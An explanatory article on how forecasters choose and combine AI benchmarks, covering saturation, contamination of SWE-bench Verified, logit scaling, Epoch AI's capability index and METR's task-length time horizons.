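# Choosing benchmarks to forecast progress in AI capabilities

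## What a forecaster needs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks have between a few hundred and a few thousand items, and the score is usually the share that a model gets right. Developers publish scores when they launch a model, and customers use them to choose between models. Forecasters plot the scores of successive models by date, fit a curve, and extend it to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability.

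Many long-range forecasts are about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters can't extrapolate it directly because it has not happened, so there are no past values to extend, and economic statistics would show it only once it was under way. It also depends on laws, investment and the speed of adoption, which all affect what a given AI system does to the world. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, therefore distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. In one survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation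 of labor.

A benchmark can stand in only for capability, so a forecaster has to estimate when models will reach a certain score and then judge what that score would mean for the world. The second step is often the weaker one, because nobody knows what exam score would correspond to a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Sarma and colleagues suggest signs that are easier to interpret, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

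A good stand-in is relevant to the target and has items ranging from easy to very hard, so that it can measure progress for years. Its scores are comparable over a long period, contain little noise, and remain meaningful after developers begin training for the test. This last requirement is hard to meet because benchmarks are designed to give developers something to aim for. In an interview with Stanford HAI, the institute that produces the annual AI Index, Vanessa Parli called a benchmark "essentially a goal for the AI system to hit".

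### The tests in common use

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), from 2020, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* that frontier models, those among the most capable when released, now score above 88% on it. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, has 2,500 much harder questions written by specialists in many fields. Voss gives the best score without tools as 46.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released by April 2026. Its successors probably do better. Both are broad general benchmarks, which sample knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

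GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that a web search gives little help. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 38.8% when the test appeared in November 2023, and that the best model scored 87.7% by late 2025. In September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index because the leading models had little room left to improve on it. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, contains original mathematics problems, the hardest of them at research level.

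SWE-bench Verified is a narrow task suite, a set of tasks from one kind of work where success matters in itself. It has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from twelve open-source software projects. The model receives a report or request along with the project's code, edits the code, and passes if hidden automated tests then run without failures. The highest score found is 87.6%, reported for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 by the website Live in the Future.

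### Breadth and relevance

Breadth is the range of subjects or skills that a test samples. Relevance is how much a forecaster can learn about the target from success on the test. A broad test isn't necessarily relevant, though the two qualities are easy to confuse because transformative AI would presumably be good at many things. MMLU is about as broad as an exam can be, but almost no jobs consist of answering multiple-choice questions. AI research is a single occupation, yet Sarma and colleagues regard its automation as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability.

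If abilities tend to rise together, a broad test can help predict performance on work it doesn't include. Its average score is also hard to raise by tuning a model for one subject. Forecasters rely on these properties when they use a capability index, which is a single number per model estimated from many benchmarks.

A model can lead a general capability index and still fall short at a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI. None met the organization's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its own capability index. The tasks come from one employer, so the result is weak evidence about work in general. Models can also rank differently on a general index than on benchmarks for a specific field. According to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not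 on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general index against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. A forecaster who cared about software and read only the general index would have put these two models in the wrong order.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject breadth as a goal. They call it a mistake to build a benchmark around shares of GDP or official lists of occupations. Instead, they test eleven domains where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, biology and AI that improves AI, and leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model they tested scores 12%. Their argument depends on where they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to arise, which is a different question from when AI will transform the world. A change on the scale of the industrial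 revolution would eventually have to reach the omitted sectors, but if it starts with faster research, a forecaster would see it first in the domains they test.

Even a close resemblance to real work doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is relevant. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked people who maintain three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI models' code changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes that passed the automated tests. The benchmark measured whether code passes certain checks, but readers took it to measure whether a model can do a programmer's job. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

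### The S-shaped curve

Percentages are a poor scale for extrapolation because they cannot go below 0 or above 100, so scores follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. When a test is far too hard for current models, even large improvements barely move the score. The score climbs fast once models start to answer typical questions correctly, then flattens again when only the hardest questions remain.

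A standard remedy is to convert the score p into a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 2% about −3.9, and 98% about +3.9. If a series of models improves steadily in logits, its percentage scores follow an S-shaped curve.

Take a line of models that starts at 2% and gains one logit a year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
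|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3.9 | −2.9 | −1.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Score | 2% | 5% | 13% | 29% | 53% | 75% | 89% | 96% |
| Straight line through years 0 and 1 | 2% | 5% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 18% | 22% | 25% |

The underlying rate of improvement is constant throughout this example. A forecaster who extends a straight line through the first two scores will still predict about 15% in year four, when the true figure is 53%. It is just as easy to overestimate scores in the middle of the curve, where a line through years three and four reaches almost 100% in year six, when the models score 89%.

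The steady gain in logits is an assumption, and actual scores can depart from it. Converting scores to logits also requires the correct floor and ceiling. Guessing averages 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a score of 30% represents very little skill. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will mistake the plateau near 95% for a slowdown in AI progress.

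Random error matters most when scores are near 0% or 100%. For a test of n questions, the standard error of a score p, in logits, is roughly 1 / √(n·p·(1 − p)). With 500 questions, that is 0.09 logits at a score of 53% and 0.23 at 96%. The models in the table gain one logit a year, so these errors equal about one month and nearly three months of progress. At 2%, the error is close to four months. A test therefore dates progress most precisely while models score near the middle of the range, and a wide spread of question difficulty keeps them there longer. If all the questions were equally hard, the score would stay near zero for years and then rise quickly, leaving the forecaster with two or three usable points.

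Changes to the test set-up can also disrupt a long series of scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that in February 2026 the group overhauled its scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files), the test environments and the limits on how much text a model may process. Scores rose significantly. Epoch's default graph now shows only results from the new version, because combining the old and new scores would show a jump that no new model had caused. Composite measures have the same problem on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the current index and fourteen retired ones, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The company had held back changes for months to keep its index stable, then made them in September because the best models were improving so quickly. Replacing tests keeps an index useful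 to buyers, but each replacement may break the series a forecaster relies on.

### Saturation

Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. They measured saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which leading developers had used repeatedly in their own reports. If the top models are indistinguishable but not yet close to that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnant, and a better kind of model may make it useful again. Their definition leaves out human performance because a test can still distinguish between models that have all passed the human level.

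Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the noise in that gap. They estimate the noise of a score s on a test of n questions as √(s(1 − s)/√n), and combine the noise of the two scores. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by the combined noise. It approaches 1 when the gap is small relative to the noise and 0 when the gap is large. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The combined noise is 3.4 percentage points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the top five were 11.4 points apart, the index was 0.22.

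Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper classes as high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

That share depends on a choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. This treats the 500 problems of Math-500 as if there were 22. With all 500 counted, the same scores give an index of about 0.14, in the "low" class, although every top model scores above 98%. In the paper's sensitivity check, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class under the usual formula, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks saturate sooner than about how many have saturated. The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so it does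 not distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench got 0.99 even though its leading models scored only about 79%.

Age and number of questions were the factors most consistently associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This modest difference was not statistically significant on its own. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions lower the noise estimate in the saturation formula.

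Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no visible difference. Tests with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, though the sample had only four private tests, too few to settle the matter. Tests with free-form answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but not after the researchers accounted for their being newer. The only design choice with some support was having experts write the questions, since those tests were less saturated than others of similar age.

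Keeping a test secret is still useful because it makes scores harder to inflate. Artificial Analysis gave private test sets more weight in September 2026 to prevent gaming. But even a secret test will eventually saturate as models improve.

The link between a benchmark's age and saturation is a problem for forecasters, because only an old test can supply a long series of scores. Sarma and colleagues estimate that a leading benchmark often stays useful for less than two years after release, which is a short record from which to project a decade of progress. Developers have also begun to advertise feats that no standard benchmark includes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a model completed a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Saturation is one reason why some forecasters link many tests together and others measure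 the length of the tasks a model can finish, a scale with no built-in maximum.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500. For more than a year it was the standard measure of progress in AI programming. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress.

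Its engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a hidden test that requires a detail the task never mentions. For example, one task is to add a feature to a code-analysis tool, and its tests fail any solution without a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. Other tests checked for features that the description left out. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%.

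The other defect was contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The problems come from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. The Google model gave details of one fix from the task's identification number alone. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, as METR notes. But OpenAI also presented evidence of contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

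These defects could badly mislead a forecaster. Measured against a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is a gain of 0.35 logits. If the 82 faulty problems were unsolvable without inside knowledge, the real ceiling would be 83.6%, and the same rise would be a gain of about 1.25 logits, more than three times as large. A forecaster cannot tell from the scores alone which reading is right, and the 87.6% score of April 2026 doesn't fit either one well. To reach it, a model must have passed at least 20 of the faulty problems, by remembering the published fix or by guessing what the hidden tests required.

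OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) concludes from this episode that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, including the results of audits, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. A forecaster could use that second score to check whether a plateau in scores comes from the models or from the test.

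## Combining many tests into one capability index

SWE-bench Verified gave forecasters about eighteen months of scores before OpenAI withdrew its support, and the last of those scores are hard to interpret. Other tests cover earlier and later years, but 60% on one means something different from 60% on another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to join these short series into a long one. Three of the authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. Their method rates every model's capability and every test's difficulty on the same scale, and estimates all the ratings together from existing scores. Epoch AI uses this method to publish the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates regularly.

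One reason to combine many tests is that any single test measures only a limited range of capability. FrontierMath is too hard to separate the first GPT from GPT-2, and WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, is probably too easy to separate OpenAI's o1 from o3. But the tests' ranges overlap, so a forecaster can use the scores of models evaluated on both an easy test and a hard one to estimate how much the two tests differ in difficulty. With enough overlaps, the forecaster can compare models that have no test in common.

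The method estimates capability without using release dates or computing budgets, so nothing forces the estimates to rise at a steady rate. If they still fall near a straight line when plotted by date, a forecaster has some reason to extend the line. The method also takes little work because it reuses existing results, whereas leaderboards that rank models by popular vote need a constant supply of voters. And a defective test distorts the index less as one of several dozen inputs than it would as the only measure.

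### One formula for models and tests

The expected score of model m on test b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the test's difficulty and α_b the test's slope. The function σ is the inverse of the logit and converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The slope determines how fast scores rise as models improve. It is steep if all the questions are about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

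The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A student may score 70% because they are strong or because the exam was easy. If some students sat both exams, their results show how much harder one was, and the tester can then put everyone on the same scale. In standard item response theory, each "item" is a single question, scored right or wrong. Ho and colleagues instead apply the formula to average scores on whole tests.

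Two example tests each have a slope of 2. The easy one has a difficulty of 2.0 and the hard one 3.5. The table follows a series of models that improves by 0.55 units a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate for the frontier. On their scale, GPT-4.5 is at about 2.1 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

| Capability | Easy test (difficulty 2.0) | Hard test (difficulty 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 55% | 6% |
| 2.65 | 79% | 15% |
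| 3.20 | 92% | 35% |
| 3.75 | 97% | 62% |

The easy test is more useful for tracking progress in the first year, when its score rises by 24 points and the hard test's by less than half as much. The hard test becomes more useful between 2.65 and 3.20, where it gains 20 points and the easy test gains 13. By the last year, the easy test can measure almost no further progress.

Which test estimates capability more precisely also changes as models improve. At a capability of 2.10, an error of one percentage point on the easy test changes the estimate by 0.02 units, or about two weeks of progress, while the same error on the hard test changes it by 0.09 units, or two months. At 3.75, a one-point error changes the estimate by almost four months of progress on the easy test and by two weeks on the hard test.

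Now suppose that a forecaster knows the difficulty and slope of the easy test but not those of the hard one. Two models score 79% and 92% on the easy test, so their capabilities are 2.65 and 3.20. On the hard test they score 15% and 35%, or −1.7 and −0.6 in logits. The stronger model is 1.1 logits higher on the hard test and 0.55 units higher in capability, so the hard test's slope is 2. The weaker model is 1.7 logits short of a 50% score, which at that slope is 0.85 units, so the hard test's difficulty is 2.65 + 0.85 = 3.5. A later model that takes only the hard test and scores 62% must have a capability of 3.75.

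### Fitting the formula to real scores

Real scores rarely agree this neatly. A model might score 79% on the easy test, which implies a capability of 2.65, and 35% on the hard one, which implies 3.20. Ho and colleagues reconcile such estimates by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. With the two tests' values held fixed, the best fit is 3.09. This is closer to the hard test's estimate because the hard test is more sensitive to differences in capability at that level.

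The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together until the total error stops falling. A mild penalty on large values discourages extreme estimates, which might otherwise arise for a model with near-perfect scores on every test it took. The calculation usually takes a few seconds at most.

The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings, so the method depends on different benchmarks having some models in common. Ho and colleagues drop any model with three or fewer scores and, in the main analysis, use only data from 2023 onwards because earlier results are sparse. Some of the scores come from Epoch AI's own test runs, which use a consistent set-up, and others come from outside sources, where the set-up often varies.

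The resulting scale is arbitrary in two ways. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. For example, 2 × (12.65 − 12.0) and 2 × (2.65 − 2.0) both give 1.3 logits. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also changes no prediction, since 1 × (5.3 − 4.0) is again 1.3. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The estimates changed very little when they used other benchmarks as the anchor.

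The fitted S-shaped curve predicts scores fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25. A simpler formula, in which scores rise in a straight line between 0 and 100%, fits just as well overall. The data therefore support a single scale with a floor and a ceiling on each test, but not the S-shaped curve in particular.

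### The trend and its extension to 2028

To measure progress at the frontier, Ho and colleagues keep only the models that set a new record when they appeared. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. The fitted line rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues extend the line by three years and project a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028. Adding three years of growth at 0.55 per year to GPT-5's 2.65 gives 4.3, close to their figure. Using the ends of the interval for the slope gives a range of 4.0 to 4.7. A model at 4.4 would score 86% on the hard test in the example above.

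The slope doesn't depend much on which of the 38 benchmarks are included. Refitting the statistical model 100 times, each time without a random selection of tests, gave a median slope of 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date matters more. Including AI models from before 2023 lowers the slope to 0.42 and the projection to about 3.8. The projection falls by more than half a unit, which equals about a year of progress, so the choice of starting date affects the forecast about as much as the statistical uncertainty in the slope does.

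The projection also assumes that the causes of past progress will persist. Ho and colleagues separate two causes, growth in training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) and better algorithms, with the formula C = k × ln(F) + b. C is the model's capability score, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units to the score.

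Among record-setting models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. If compute had stopped growing when GPT-5 appeared and algorithms had continued to improve at that rate, the frontier would reach only about 3.5 by October 2028. This estimate is rough, since estimates of the annual gain at fixed compute from the three Llama families range from 0.1 to 0.5 units. Still, it shows how much a forecast of the index depends on a forecast of investment.

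It is much less clear what a capability of 4.4 would mean in practice. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing it with familiar models, which makes 4.4 about three more jumps like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or converting it into the length of task a model can complete. They concede that intuitions about such jumps are vague. For example, they estimate the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, yet many people found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later change less noticeable, and that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because few scores exist from that period.

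### The public index

The ECI uses the same formula on a more convenient scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and these two values determine all the others. The scale has no maximum, and a value is meaningful only in comparison with others. In theory, a ten-point difference represents the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale. The two anchor models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 ECI points, and a rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. Google DeepMind has no rights over the index, and Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code for it.

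A long series can show what no single test could, such as how long each model held the lead. GPT-4 led the index from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. Claude 3 Opus was ahead by only 0.3 points, and the 90% interval for GPT-4 ran from 121 to 130, so the date of the change is uncertain. More recently, new high scores have come faster. According to index data that Epoch AI retrieved on September 1, 2026, the top score was 153.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, 158.6 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June.

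Epoch fits a straight line to the scores of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and first appeared in September 2024. This line rises 14 points a year, while the line for other models rose 6. The reasoning line, extended beyond June 2026, reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for a new record model. The actual record that month was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The line does not reach 174 until about April 2027.

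One model at the edge of the interval is weak evidence of faster progress, partly because the index changes. Epoch refits it whenever new scores arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if that model has no new results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the September data and 162 when Lee compared it with GPT-6 Astra. Small gaps between models also mean little. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress, and at least three other models had central estimates inside it.

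Epoch has also replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. This model starts with a wide range of possible values for each quantity and narrows it as data come in, so every result has a range of plausible values. The published ECI is the average of that range, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The new fit also allows for more noise in some benchmarks than in others, and for less noise in scores near 0 or 100%. For example, a test whose scores typically vary by 10 points around an expected 50% should vary by only about 3 points around an expected 98%.

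The distribution Epoch uses for the noise can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch replaces 100% with 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. This is probably because tiny percentage differences near 100% are large in logits. For example, 99.9% is 6.9 logits and 99.99% is 9.2. Epoch requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which gives some protection, but it also keeps those models' extreme scores.

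### What an ECI value implies for particular tests

A forecaster can use the formula in reverse to turn a projected ECI into expected scores. Epoch AI gives an example with two tests of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
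|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that is two and a half years for WeirdML and eleven months for ARC-AGI. Near the middle of its range, WeirdML's score changes less with each ECI point, but forecasters can use it to track progress for much longer. At an ECI of 174, the formula implies scores of about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI.

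The scores below show one mathematics test taking over from another. They come from data that Epoch AI published for an earlier version of the index. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains problems in the style of a selective American high-school competition. A dash means the dataset has no score.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
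| LLaMA-65B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini, high setting | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5, medium setting | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

Models were already scoring near the top of GSM8K when they began to solve OTIS Mock AIME problems, and their FrontierMath scores barely rose until their OTIS Mock AIME scores were high. Someone following FrontierMath alone would have seen almost no progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, even though the two models are seven ECI points apart.

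The implied scores are averages, and individual models can score far above or below them. OpenAI's o3-mini on its medium setting and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning both had an ECI of 138.6 in this dataset, but they scored 64% and 40%, respectively, on OTIS Mock AIME. An ECI forecast is therefore a poor guide to a particular model's score on a particular test, and Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating the test's own scores may sometimes be better.

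Errors in a test also distort the conversion. Epoch later found faults in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's original version. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now rescales scores on flawed tests so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. With a ceiling of 57%, GPT-5's 25% becomes 44%, and the test looks much easier for the models. Epoch similarly corrects for guessing, so a raw score of 40% on a test with four options per question becomes 20%.

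### Average scores and hidden weights

One of several weaknesses Ho and colleagues name in their method is its use of average scores. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but it enters the fit as one number per model, with the same weight as a test of a few dozen questions. A question-by-question analysis would use the full data and give longer tests more influence. Ho and colleagues respond that many benchmarks publish only averages. Using averages lets them include far more tests, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier attempts to apply item response theory to language models. The wider range makes the long series possible.

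Using averages also makes a test's weight depend on how its makers package it. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty, the same questions count twice. The example model, with 79% on the easy test and 35% on the hard one, had a fitted capability of 3.09. Splitting the easy test in half would, without changing any of the model's answers, lower that to 2.96, a loss of nearly three months of progress.

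Double counting can happen in practice. FrontierMath enters the public index as two benchmarks, one for tiers 1 to 3 and one for tier 4, each in an old and a new version. When a model has scores on both versions, Epoch uses only the new score, which avoids some of the double counting. Ho and colleagues think the proper solution is to use question-level data from many good benchmarks.

### New tests look too hard

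The difficulty estimates for the newest tests are probably too high. When every model scores close to zero, the data come from the flat part of the curve, where difficulty and slope are hard to estimate separately. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.65 and scores 2% on a new test. The test's difficulty is 4.6 if its slope is 2, but 3.6 if its slope is 4. At 0.55 units a year, models would reach 50% almost two years earlier with the steeper slope.

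Ho and colleagues acknowledge the bias and give these tests wider error bars. The bias has a limited effect on the capability estimates, which rest mainly on tests where models score in the middle range. But anyone who uses the index to predict when models will saturate a new benchmark will tend to predict too late a date. These forecasts are least reliable just after the benchmark's release, when people most want them.

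### Which abilities the index measures

An index can be no more relevant to transformative AI than the tests in it. Ho and colleagues say that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks in general lack realism and cover only a small part of economically useful work. They reply that anyone who distrusts the mix can refit the statistical model to a selection of tests, or give more weight to the relevant ones, as long as enough AI models have taken them.

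Their check with randomly dropped tests doesn't resolve this objection, because a random sample from a pool weighted towards mathematics will usually be weighted the same way. Epoch's subject-specific indexes are more informative. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks, six points above its software engineering score. That gap equals about five months of progress at the frontier, so the choice of tests can noticeably change a model's score even when the overall trend is stable.

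The public index has broadened since the paper and now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Its inputs include three measures closer to real work: METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete; GDPval, a set of professional tasks; and the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects. These three are still a small part of the total, but including them in the index makes them harder to use as independent checks on the ECI.

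Developers may also train for the tests they expect to report. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks that at least one major developer had publicized with ten that none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicized tests, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. This suggests that any distortion is not large, but a comparison of so few tests could miss a modest one, and it would not detect inflation that affected both groups equally.

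Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are. Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Epoch counters this by running tests itself and taking results from independent leaderboards, which publish a model's score even if it is low.

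## Measuring how long a task AI can complete

If one model has an ECI of 174 and another has 160, a forecaster can tell which is stronger, but not what work either could do. The evaluator METR uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

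METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), METR chose them as examples of work with which AI could assist AI research. There is a good argument for this focus in forecasting, though it would be a serious weakness in a general exam. AI companies improve their models by writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks. Models that could do this work would speed up the development of their successors, whose abilities would probably extend well beyond software. A forecaster who could follow only one occupation on the way to transformative AI should therefore probably choose AI research.

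There are signs that the feedback has begun. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met if AI progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share offering, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR then published an investigation of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concludes from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

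The other argument for measuring task length is that working hours put very different tasks on a common scale, and most people have some idea of what a colleague can do in an hour or a day.

### Timing people and testing models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were research engineering problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. The team also wrote 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, because early models such as GPT-2 could do nothing longer. These are five of the tasks:

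| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, with custom code for graphics chips |

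METR measured human times by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks. They worked in the same software environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR's staff timed the very short tasks themselves. The team collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so successes after one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

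Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored each attempt. For tasks scored on a scale, Kwa and colleagues chose a pass mark to represent human performance. They also gave less weight to tasks that resembled one another, so that a family of 16 similar tasks counted as much as four unrelated ones.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

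Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the S-shaped function from the capability index. The fit gives the 50% horizon h and the slope β, the number of logits a model loses each time the task length doubles. The formula is very close to the one behind the ECI. The main difference is that Ho and colleagues infer a test's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR bases each task's difficulty on the time it takes people, before any model has tried it.

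### What 50% and 80% mean

Take a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. The curve gives these success rates:

| Task length | 15 min | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 8% |

An 80% success rate is 1.39 in logits. At 0.6 logits per doubling, the task has to be 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, or about five times shorter. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about 48 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so this slope is realistic.

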